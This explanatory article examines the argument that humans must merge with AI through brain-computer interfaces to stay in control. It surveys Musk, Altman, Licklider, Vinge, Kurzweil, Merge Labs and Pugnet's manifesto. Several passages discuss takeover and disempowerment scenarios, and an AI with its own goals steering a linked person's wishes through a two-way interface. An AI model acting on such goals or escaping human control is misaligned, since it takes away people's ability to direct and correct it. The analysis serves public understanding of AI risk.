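# The argument that humans must merge with AI to stay in control

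## Who says humans must merge with AI, and what do they mean?

Some technologists expect AI to become far more capable than any human. They argue that people who stay as they are will then lose their influence over how the world is run. They propose connecting the human brain to AI through a fast, direct link, so that people share the AI's abilities and keep their influence.

The best-known advocates of merging with AI are Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. But engineers and writers have proposed closely coupling people and computers since at least 1960, for different reasons, and some of the confusion about the argument comes from using the word "merge" for all of their proposals.

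Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. I. J. Good gave an early definition in the 1960s, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine". *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), quotes that definition at length. Good reasoned that such a machine could design still better machines, so human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He concluded that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

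That proviso is the subject of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Alignment researchers work on the AI, while advocates of merging want to change humans as well. A person could favour both, and someone would still have to align the AI in a merged pair.

### What a brain-computer interface does

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both, without using muscles or senses. For example, a BCI can let someone type a sentence without using their fingers.

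*Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Neuralink's N1 implant works. A device the size of a quarter sits in an opening in the skull, and 64 wires, each thinner than a hair, extend from it into the brain. Electrodes along the wires pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and the implant sends them to a phone or tablet. Software then translates the signals into an action, such as moving a cursor.

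What a brain implant can do for its user depends on where its electrodes go. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, surgeons put an implant in the motor cortex to let a paralysed person steer a cursor or a robotic arm, and in the speech centre to help someone speak again. Electrodes right against the neurons get the clearest signal, but placing them deeper in the brain risks more tissue damage, and scarring weakens the signal over time.

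All of that is reading. Writing means stimulating neurons so that something reaches the brain without passing through the eyes or ears. The difference matters for the argument because a device that only reads works like a keyboard. The user can perhaps give the AI orders faster, but the AI's answer still comes back through a screen or loudspeaker. It is hard to see how a human and an AI could think as one that way. Yet Altman has leaned towards such a device. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, he said at a press dinner that he wanted to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and added, "Maybe I want read-only."

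### Four meanings of "merging"

In the strict sense, a merger couples a human brain and an AI so closely that, by design, they think and act as one. People use the word for at least four arrangements, some of which are much looser.

Musk's version is the implant. It gets close to the neurons and therefore gets a clear signal, but only from a very small area. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) puts the coverage of a thousand electrodes at no more than 0.001% of the brain, which is plenty for controlling a cursor and very little for following a thought that involves many regions. (Aleph builds a competing kind of device, so it has a reason to stress the point.)

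Other developers want a device that needs no surgery. The familiar method is EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from outside the head, but only as a blurred whole. Newer companies are trying ultrasound, which R&D World calls the "soft merge", in contrast to Neuralink's "hard merge". "Non-invasive" is a matter of degree, though, since one startup's cap would work only after the user inhaled charged nanoparticles that travel into the brain.

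In a third usage, merging means relying heavily on ordinary software, without any interface to the brain. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot", and he counted both as forms of the merge. He thought the merge had already begun through phones, social media feeds and search engines.

Uploading aims to copy a mind, or at least its memories, onto a computer. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind*, an October 2026 survey, lists it alongside freezing brains in liquid nitrogen among proposed ways to keep a self going after death. An upload leaves no living brain to link to anything, so the case for fast interfaces barely applies to it.

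These arrangements differ so much in risk and difficulty that evidence for one seldom applies to another. For example, people's dependence on their phones is no reason to think that surgeons can connect a brain to a superintelligence, or that doing so would make anyone safer.

### From better work to self-defence

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that a computer should do the clerical work in real time, while the human set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He drew on a record of his own working hours from 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that took him seconds to understand, and he had to convert the results of six experiments on speech into a common form before he could compare them. He was the only subject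 and admitted that the sample was inadequate.

He hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly". For this he asked for a desk surface on which person and machine could both draw, a large wall display, and a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. Today we would call this good software and a good screen, although his phrase now suggests an implant.

Licklider also did not expect the partnership to keep humans in charge forever. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Symbiosis was for the interval before then. Based on an Air Force study group's forecast, he estimated that there would be 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Musk, by contrast, wants a coupling that still protects people after machines have surpassed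 them, which is a much harder goal.

Vinge took up the question of safety in his 1993 essay. He used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. An AI waking up was one possible route. Another was that interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that their users counted as superhumanly intelligent. He called this second route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

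Most of the projects Vinge suggested were modest, such as chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, better tools for artists, and network access away from the desk. He also considered direct links to the brain. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel alongside a person's existing senses would be far harder.

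He was one of the first writers to look for safety in a closer coupling of people and machines, and he had hoped that amplification would prove the safer path. He reported that it had not, because humans' evolutionary history makes them treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified human one. He still thought amplification might give people more options.

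Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, was more confident and tested implants on himself. In 1998 a doctor put a chip in his arm, and for nine days doors opened and lights came on as he walked through his department. In 2002 he had electrodes implanted in the nerves of his left forearm. Scientific American's *Self-Styled Cyborg Dreams of Outwitting Superintelligent Machines* recounts how he closed his fist in New York and a robotic hand in Reading copied the gesture. His wife, Irena, received a similar implant, and when she moved her hand, his nervous system received a pulse. The 2002 implant was a very crude way to read signals from his nerves and write signals to them, and neither of his implants touched his brain.

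Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) introduced Warwick with the thought that people who want to stop machines from taking over had better become more like them. Warwick made the case himself in *Cyborg 1.0*, a 2000 article for the magazine Wired. He argued that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves and then give them real power. Chip implants linking people to those machines might let humans harness that intelligence, and without the implants humans would become "second-class citizens". Musk made essentially the same argument some 17 years later. But Warwick thought his project gave humans only "a chance to hang in there a bit longer".

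Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI researcher at Google, wants the merger for its own sake. He published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. He expects humans and machines to merge in 2045 and, R&D World reports, intelligence to have expanded a millionfold by then. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, the startup with the inhaled nanoparticles. At the announcement, he said that the whole point of humans is to "expand who we are" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He also complained there that smartphones and other external devices slow people's access to AI. Musk makes a similar complaint about the link between people and AI, but Kurzweil's stated reason for wanting a better link is growth.

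Musk sees merging as a defence. He argued in 2017 that people would have to connect their brains to technology to keep up with AI, or risk becoming useless, "or like a pet", as quoted by Forlini. In his essay that year, Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant. The argument has since gained supporters who do not run technology companies. For example, *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, expresses doubt that humans can keep their collective grasp on the world without new technologies besides AI, and names an accelerated fusion of people and machines as one of them.

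### Merge Labs and the devices of 2026

Since writing his essay, Altman has co-founded Merge Labs, a BCI research laboratory. On January 15, 2026, OpenAI, which Altman runs, announced that it was investing in the lab but did not disclose the terms. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites Bloomberg for a seed round of $252 million and TechCrunch for $250 million, and names Bain Capital and the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the other investors. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* reports a valuation of roughly $850 million. Altman took part as a founder "in a personal capacity".

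The announcement, OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), gives Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI describes BCIs as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, and promises interfaces with much higher bandwidth, which would carry more information per second. The announcement doesn't mention superintelligence or people losing control, and the word "agency" is the closest it comes to either.

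The co-founder Alex Blania, who also runs Altman's identity-verification project World, did connect the company with the arrival of very capable AI. He told Core Memory that a device of this kind was as important as artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work), because the device would make such AI "meaningful to us" and widen human experience. This view is closer to Kurzweil's than to Musk's, and an investor could accept all of it and still think that merging does nothing for safety.

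Merge Labs plans to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, which reaches many centimetres into the brain, while today's implants reach a few millimetres. Proteins attached to the neurons would strengthen the signal. The founders have not said how they would deliver the proteins, but the likely route is gene therapy, and no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for a single adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The early hardware might have to sit under the skull, on the membrane around the brain, so even this company may begin with surgery. Blania expects the work to take many years.

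Existing devices are valuable but narrow in what they do. By Forlini's count in November 2026, about 26 people had a Neuralink implant, up from seven a year earlier. All of them had severe disabilities, and they can text friends, post on social media and play video games without moving a hand. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the company's first implant in January 2024 and can play chess on a laptop by thinking about where the cursor should go. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, Ashlee Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain". That overstates it, because the implant sends Arbaugh's intentions out to a computer and he looks at the screen to see the result. The rival company Synchron had put its Stentrode, which does not require opening the skull, into 15 people. Subsense was still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed in September was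 a non-working mock-up. No brain implant was yet on the US market, though a company called Neuvotion was selling an AI-guided wearable that helps restore movement after a stroke or spinal cord injury. Its chief executive, Chad Bouton, thinks US regulators might clear a first implant within three or four years. People in the industry expect the merging of minds and machines to take decades after that.

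## What are the premises of the argument?

Musk has mostly made his case in short remarks during interviews. He gave the shortest complete version in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), a podcast interview for Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman then ran. Musk said that with a better link to their computers, people could each become an "AI human symbiote". He argued that if anyone who wanted the link could have it, nobody would need to fear an AI serving a dictator, because "we are the AI, collectively".

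The long version of the argument is in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 38,000-word essay that the blogger Tim Urban published on Wait But Why in 2017. Urban interviewed Musk for it and quotes him at length in the last part, "The Great Merger". He is sympathetic to the argument and describes himself as somewhere between believing the idea and taking Musk's word for it.

Neither man numbers the steps, but they are roughly these:

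1. People will build superintelligence.
2. Unaugmented humans, meaning people with no brain interface or comparable enhancement, will then lose their economic and political weight (the obsolescence premise).
3. Only those who share in AI's abilities will be able to steer what happens.
4. The slow link between brain and computer is what keeps people from sharing in those abilities (the bandwidth premise).
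5. A fast enough link would make the AI part of the person, so that it was no longer a separate agent.
6. The person's goals would go on steering what the merged pair does (the agency premise).
7. Such links can arrive in time and reach many people.

Conclusion: humans must merge with AI to stay in control.

For Musk, merging means a brain implant. He needs the first three premises to show that people have a problem, and the other four to show that an implant would solve it.

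### Why people would need to share in AI's abilities

In 2015 Urban asked Musk whether he would ever help to build superintelligent AI, and Musk replied that people shouldn't build it. By 2017, Wait But Why reports, Musk had given up warning people about AI, which he said was having no impact, and had decided to help develop it in a good way. He expected superintelligence partly because of AI's progress in games. AI had just beaten the best players at Go, which gives players far more freedom than chess. It could not yet win at computer games such as Dota 2, but Musk thought it would, and he saw reality as the same kind of problem with even more freedom. Altman thought, more generally, that science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow, so superhuman AI would come unless people destroyed themselves first.

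Both men treat superintelligence as unstoppable. The argument needs a claim this strong, because if governments could agree not to build superintelligence, nobody would have to merge with it. Musk still holds this view. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, he guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, and said he couldn't stop it even if he wanted to. *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, the magazine's article on the interview, describes his forecasts as ranging "from the unsettling to the downright weird".

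Urban bases the obsolescence premise on how humans treat other animals. Humans have power over animals because they are more intelligent, and they often do the most damage without meaning to, because a creature or an ecosystem is in their way. A superintelligence could likewise push people aside without hating them. Musk made the same comparison, using gorillas and chimpanzees, in a television interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*.

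Even if AI does become far more capable than people, it doesn't follow that people must share in its abilities to have any say. Patients choose their surgeons and company boards hire engineers, though neither could do the work themselves. Musk has to explain why people couldn't direct a superintelligence in the same way. He does so by asking how, if the AIs are separate from people and vastly more intelligent, anyone could ensure that their goals don't run against the interests of humanity.

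The case for merging depends on pessimism about alignment. If researchers found a reliable way to align a separate superintelligence, unaugmented people could steer events by telling it what they wanted. Urban grants that experts have plenty of ideas for building superintelligence safely, though they agree little on which is best. He then divides the future world into AI and "everyone else", and reports that Musk thinks the only good option in such a world is "To be AI".

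### Why a faster link might help

Musk thinks low bandwidth holds people back. Someone using a phone, for example, puts out information by moving two thumbs. He told Urban that an AI will act without waiting for people who communicate that slowly. Fortune (2017) reported that at a summit in Dubai that February, he again blamed the speed of the connection, "particularly output".

The bandwidth premise is that people can't share in AI's abilities because typing with their thumbs is too slow. Typing is certainly slow, but it is much less obvious that this is what holds people back. Someone with an instant link to a superintelligence might still be unable to follow its reasoning. Strad, a recent graduate who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum and finds some comfort in the idea of merging, asks whether people could comprehend reasoning at that level at all.

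The gap between fast access and shared ability also appears in the Wait But Why essay. Urban and the writer Ramez Naam worked out four levels at which an interface might give someone knowledge from the cloud. At the lowest, a person asks a question in thought and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye. At the next, they ask and a second later know the answer, as if they had remembered it. At the third, the knowledge is so immediate that they can't tell whether it was in their brain or in the cloud. At the top level, they can understand anything in depth, so that after downloading *Moby Dick* they would have opinions about its themes. Naam thought reaching the top level would take a very long time, if it ever happened. Yet steering a superintelligence seems to require that level, because a person would have to judge whether its plans were good.

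Musk next argues that, with enough bandwidth, the AI would become part of its user. He describes it as a "tertiary layer", a digital layer added to the brain's limbic system, which he associates with instinct, and its cortex, which does the thinking. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he told Urban. Urban compares this to how people say that they are hungry, rather than that their limbic system is. In the same way, someone whose AI had just solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves.

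The idea clicked for Urban one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, both of them ended up confused. This may be because he describes how a merger would feel, while the argument depends on whether the AI and its user would share goals. In his own example, the limbic system pushes a person to procrastinate while the cortex pushes them to work. This feels like one person struggling with themselves, but the two systems still conflict, and the person may not get any work done. An AI could likewise feel like part of its user and still have different goals.

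The agency premise therefore needs separate support. Musk comes closest to stating it when he tells Urban that if AI "is linked to human will", especially the will of a great many people, the outcome will be one that many people want, because it will be "a function of their will". This assumes that the person influences the AI more than the AI influences the person. Strad also expects an AI that is part of us to have motives tied to ours more firmly than if engineers had programmed them in, but presents this as an intuition. However, a link that carries signals in both directions could also let the AI change what the person wants. Urban warns earlier in the essay that a hacker might use a brain interface to alter someone's thoughts or vote without their knowledge. A superintelligence linked to the brain would have at least as much access as the hacker.

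### Whether merging could come soon enough

Musk told Urban that people shouldn't develop superintelligence "too far before being able to do a merged brain-computer interface". Timing was also why he chose implants over genetic enhancement. A child takes twenty years to grow up, and he thought people didn't have that long.

In 2017 Musk expected healthy people to be able to use an implant in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for people with disabilities. That range ends in 2027 and already looks optimistic, since everyone with a Neuralink implant in November 2026 had a severe disability. Naam had told Urban that 50 years might pass before people began to install interfaces for reasons other than disability, and that mass adoption would take even longer, though he hoped he was wrong. If Musk is right that AI will overtake all of humanity in about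 five years, interfaces would arrive far too late on Naam's timetable.

This premise also requires the links to reach a great many people, as well as arrive in time. Musk told Urban that everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, and that "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide about the future together. If the links were implants, that would mean billions of brain operations.

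### Altman's argument from two species

In his 2017 essay, Altman bases his case for the merge on rivalry and doesn't discuss the speed of the link. He argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. He would therefore like people and AI to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

Altman's argument assumes that a superhuman AI would want to dominate, but he gives no reason to think so. An AI could be far better than people at nearly everything without wanting to rule them, and alignment researchers are trying to build such an AI.

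If an AI did want to dominate, it isn't clear that connecting it to people's brains would make it stop. In Altman's picture, the rivalry ends because the members of the team care about each other, which depends on their goals. Such a team might not need a physical connection between brains and machines. Altman seems to accept this, since he counts a close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging. But then his argument is hard to distinguish from a call for alignment, because an AI that cares about everyone's well-being is roughly what alignment researchers hope for.

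Altman also promises less than Musk does. Being on a team doesn't mean running it, and the phones, feeds and search engines that he counts as the start of the merge are discouraging examples. He writes that phones "control us and tell us what to do when", and that the others determine how people feel and what they think. The algorithms behind them optimize for what their creators tell them to, in ways that no single person understands any more. Altman admits that he found them very hard to resist and became "extremely addicted to the internet". If people have already begun to merge in this sense, their own goals have not steered the result.

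He hopes that humans have a future at all. He guesses that people will either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.) Because his argument is about whole species, no individual could make themselves safe by merging alone. He asks for worldwide coordination and warns that it takes time.

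### "Phase Lock" and the limits of outside control

*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto published on October 2, makes the most recent version of the case. Saturnin Pugnet complains, as Musk does, that people are trying to steer AI with keyboards, screens and clicks. What he calls "the bandwidth problem" includes more than this slow link, because he argues that AI is becoming more capable while people's ability to "direct, understand, and govern it" fails to keep up. A faster link might help people direct an AI, but their ability to understand it is also limited by the brain. Pugnet expects BCIs eventually to widen the bandwidth of the mind as well, which is a much more ambitious goal than a faster link.

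Pugnet then distinguishes two ways to align AI with humans. "Alignment-by-control" constrains the machine from outside. An example would be a rule that an AI must get a person's approval before it spends money. "Alignment-by-integration" couples human values and intentions directly to the machine. He concedes that control may hold for the next few years, but writes that "only integration will last" and that people have to settle its terms before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

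Pugnet's summary of his case asserts that every outside constraint eventually fails against a more capable machine, a point Musk leaves as a question. If that is true, people who don't merge with AI will eventually lose their say. This is a strong claim about methods that researchers are still inventing, and the summary gives no argument for it.

According to Pugnet, BCIs would help with alignment in three ways. The brain would serve as a blueprint for an aligned intelligence, brain signals would teach AI what people want more directly than their writings and other products do, and the link between brain and AI would become faster. Only the faster link requires people to be connected to an AI while it acts. Researchers could study the brain's design, or train an AI on recordings from volunteers, to build a separate AI that better understood human values. That would be a success for alignment,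 but most people would have less reason to merge. The human brain is also a questionable blueprint, since Vinge worried that an amplified human mind might not be benign.

Pugnet's title borrows a term from electronics, where, he explains, a phase-locked circuit anchors itself to a master reference so that it doesn't drift. He clearly wants humans to be the reference, but coupling two systems doesn't determine which one follows the other, and the more powerful one might well become the reference.

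### Relevance, control and shared power

Advocates of merging often conflate three conclusions: that people will still have something useful to contribute, that humans will stay in control of what AI does, and that power over AI will stay widely shared. Musk distinguished the first two in Dubai, where he said that a fast brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". He raised the third with Axios, describing a "democratization of intelligence" that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolising it.

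The phrase "control problem" adds to the confusion. AI researchers generally use it to mean keeping a very capable AI under human direction. But in Altman's 2016 interview, Musk worried mostly that someone would misuse a powerful AI or that a dictator would steal it, and less that it would develop a will of its own "right off the bat". A year later he mentioned both dangers to Urban. The same remedy may not work for both, since giving everyone a share of AI could prevent a monopoly and still do nothing about AIs that have aims of their own.

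One of these outcomes could occur without the others. Suppose a surgeon has an implant through which an AI guides her hands. She is still relevant because the hospital needs her, but the AI decides where to cut. If a thousand executives merged with AI and stayed in charge of it, humans would be in control, but nearly everyone else would have lost their power. If billions of people had AI partners that made their decisions for them, AI would be spread very widely, but no human would control it.

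The table lists the premises each conclusion needs for merging to be the way to achieve it. Premise 7 has two rows because merging has to reach many people only if power is to be shared.

| Premise | Relevance | Control | Shared power | Chief proponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Musk, Altman, Pugnet |
| 2. Unaugmented humans will lose their weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Musk, Altman, Pugnet |
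| 3. Only those who share AI's abilities can steer | No | Yes | Yes | Musk, Pugnet |
| 4. The slow link prevents sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Musk, Pugnet |
| 5. A fast link makes the AI part of the person | No | Yes | Yes | Musk, Pugnet |
| 6. The person's goals steer the pair | No | Yes | Yes | Musk, Pugnet |
| 7a. Merging can arrive in time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Musk, Pugnet |
| 7b. Merging can reach many people | No | No | Yes | Musk |

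Relevance is the easiest of the three to defend. The surgeon in the example is useful even if the AI doesn't feel like part of her and her goals don't determine what it does. So even good evidence that implants make people more productive wouldn't support the agency premise or the claim that merging keeps humans in control.

Shared power also requires that many people can get hold of powerful AI to merge with, which none of the seven premises states. Musk told Altman that the brain interface had to be combined with making AI technology widely available, and that they had created OpenAI for that purpose. Urban explains the plan by borrowing Lincoln's phrase about government. OpenAI would ensure that AI was made by the people and for the people, and Neuralink would make it "of the people". By July 2026 Musk thought the OpenAI half of the plan had gone wrong. In *Elon Musk on AI* he criticised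 Altman for turning OpenAI into an $800 billion for-profit company, and said that founding it had unintentionally helped to accelerate AI.

### What the word "must" adds

The claim that humans *must* merge with AI depends on the premise that every alternative would fail, whereas the weaker claim that merging would help requires only that it have some benefit. The alternatives include stopping the development of superintelligence, aligning a separate AI, controlling AI through laws and institutions, and anything that nobody has thought of yet.

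In 2016 Musk was careful to tell Altman that he was making a prediction, not a prescription, and that this was the best alternative he could come up with, though somebody else might find a better one. Even the best of several bad options can still fail. The headline of the Axios report attributes to him the claim that humans "must merge with machines", but in the remarks it quotes he calls symbiosis with AI a "long-term aspiration" for Neuralink.

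Elsewhere, the advocates argue that merging is necessary by presenting only two options. Musk told Urban that people would either be left behind or find some way to merge. Altman offers a choice between a successful merge and fading away, and Pugnet writes, "Either we align AI or we get left behind." Anyone who accepts that there are only two options has ruled out the alternatives without examining them.

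Whether humans must merge with AI also depends on what they want. If the purpose is to stay in control, someone who would settle for a comfortable life under benevolent machines has no need to merge. Musk may be coming round to this view himself. When Beddoes asked him whether humans would still be in control in ten years, he said it was unlikely, and that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of humans. He still expected "amazing abundance" and had decided to enjoy the ride. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the argument he made in 2016 and 2017. Perhaps he no longer expects implants to arrive in time, or no longer believes that they would keep anyone in charge.

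### The weaker claim that more bandwidth helps

When Urban pointed out that people would still think far more slowly than computers even with an interface to the whole brain, Musk fell back on a weaker claim. He agreed that the interface wouldn't solve every problem, but said that raising the bandwidth by orders of magnitude "would make it better" and was "directionally correct". He was still describing Neuralink in these modest terms in August 2024, when he said its long-term goal was to improve the symbiosis between AI and humans by letting people communicate at higher volume (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a gaming professional*).

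In this form of the argument, Musk claims that a faster link is better than a slower one because it will integrate people more closely with AI and make the AI less likely to turn on them. He doesn't claim here that any particular speed is enough, or that people with implants will be in control. This claim is much easier to believe than the full argument, and showing that implants can't keep up with superintelligence doesn't refute it.

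It fits poorly with his other remark to Urban that at very low bandwidth, integration with AI is "kind of pointless". That sounds like a threshold below which a faster link makes little difference. Suppose an AI works a million times too fast for its user to follow, and an implant makes the user's link a thousand times faster. The link is then a thousand times too slow, and the AI may still act on its own.

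The fallback also leaves out the risk that a faster link could reduce human control. If the link runs both ways, more bandwidth also gives the AI more influence over the person.

Musk ended his answer to Urban by asking why anyone would go in any other direction. But people can pursue several directions at once, and they have limited money and time to divide among them. Someone could agree that faster links would help a little and still think the next billion dollars should go to alignment research.

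## Would unaugmented humans become like house pets?

Musk gave his best-known version of the obsolescence premise in June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology event in California. He said that at any rate of progress in AI, people would be "left behind by a lot" and end up so far below the machines in intelligence that they would be like house cats.

According to The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us*, Musk expected people to become like house cats in the "benign scenario". The machines would presumably look after people, but he still wanted to avoid it. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat, but what's the solution?" The best solution he could think of was to add a layer of AI to the brain, using an implant that might go in through the jugular vein.

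### Earlier pets, dogs and ants

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at MIT, made the same comparison in 1970. The Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), about a wheeled robot, quotes him as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back. He said people would then survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

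Minsky's timing was badly wrong, since he expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. His account of how people might lose control has held up better, because much of it is about dependence on computers. Power grids, airlines and government offices already relied on them in 1970. A machine that got out of hand might be hard to unplug because, as Minsky said, switching off a system that runs a country's economy "is like cutting off its food supply".

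A popular quotation from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, combines his answers to two separate questions. In the version TechRadar reprints, he foresees a time when people will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and adds that he is rooting for the machines. In Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987), Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether the growing strength of chess computers depressed him. He made the dog comparison later, when Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. (Omni magazine published the interview in a slightly different form, so an editor there may have joined the two answers.) Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, based on a 1989 interview, reports that he doubted machines would take over, so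 he is a poor source to cite for the view that people are in danger.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak changed his mind about whether being a pet would be bad. In an early 2015 interview, he wondered whether people would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on", and he expected machines to get rid of "the slow humans" so that companies ran more efficiently (Trusted Reviews, *Apple's Steve Wozniak*). By June he found the idea of being a pet comforting. He told a conference in Austin that it would "turn out really good for humans", because robots would be smart enough to know that they had to preserve nature, and humans are part of nature (Fortune, 2015). This is weak reassurance, because humans also know that they depend on nature and have still driven many species extinct.

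### What the comparison assumes

A house cat is far less intelligent than its owner, depends on the owner's goodwill, and has no say in the rules of the house. Musk's remark supports only the claim that people would be far less intelligent than AI. It doesn't follow that they would depend on AI's goodwill or have no say in the rules. The law limits how parents may treat a small child, even though the child understands very little of what they do and depends on them for everything. A voter who can't read a balance sheet still has as many votes as the finance minister.

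Musk and Wozniak also seem to care about different things. Wozniak joked that he had started feeding his dog fillet steak, on the principle of "do unto others". A dog that eats steak is doing well, but its owner still decides where it lives and whether it has puppies, and the dog can't object. Someone could accept Wozniak's future if they mainly wanted to be comfortable, but not if they wanted a say in how the world is run.

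A person can also have political power without economic importance, or the reverse. A retired teacher who sells no labour can still vote, while a migrant builder may be indispensable to a city and have no vote there. The obsolescence premise is that unaugmented people would lose both economic importance and political power, and each loss needs its own explanation.

### Would anyone pay for human work?

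People often argue that humans will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The gain comes from differences in how much of one thing each party has to give up to make another.

Suppose that in an hour a person can draft one contract or design one poster, while an AI can draft 100 contracts or design ten posters. The AI is faster at both, but in the time it takes to design one poster, it could draft ten contracts, while the person could draft only one. Both the person and the AI's owner therefore gain if the person designs posters and trades each one for five contracts. The person gets five contracts for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gives up five contracts for a poster that would have taken the AI as long to design as ten contracts take to draft.

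This doesn't guarantee that the person can live on what they earn. Suppose the AI costs $0.50 an hour and its owner can run as many copies as customers want. Since the AI designs as many posters in an hour as a human does in ten, nobody will pay a human more than $0.05 an hour for that work. Designing posters is still the person's best option, because drafting contracts would pay at most $0.005 an hour, but they would earn at most $2 for a 40-hour week.

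Wages could stay higher than this if chips or electricity were scarce, because an hour of AI would cost more and employers would be willing to pay people more too. Some customers will also pay extra for a human, as many do for live music. Even a small wage might buy a lot if AI made most goods very cheap.

Cheap goods may not be enough, though. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If they could use these resources more productively, they could push up prices until people struggled to afford necessities, even while entertainment was almost free. The paper also includes a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If the model is right, rising wages during the transition are not evidence that people's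 work will keep its value.

### Why governments might stop listening

Kulveit and colleagues think people's political influence is less safe than it looks, because elections are only part of the reason governments serve their citizens. That influence might look safer than wages because people don't have to be useful to vote.

Governments also need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order or join a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people find it hard to recognise because they have never seen a society without it.

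AI could remove a government's dependence on its citizens piece by piece. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, the government could tax their profits and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or productive. If machines did the policing and fighting, police and soldiers could no longer check the government by refusing orders. AI could also help the government predict protests and stop them early. And if AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI to find out what the law was.

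Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing workers. But Norway still needs its citizens to run nearly everything else, while a state with very capable AI might not.

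This could happen even if no AI sought power. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind its rivals. Attempts to help can also weaken people's position. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on the government for that income and have less influence over it because it no longer needs their taxes.

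Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. This is close to Musk's house cat, although it could happen without a superintelligence that wanted pets. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues themselves compare humans to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

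*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI progress stalled while employers and governments still needed people for important work, the process the scenarios describe would stall too.

### How AI compares with human workers in late 2026

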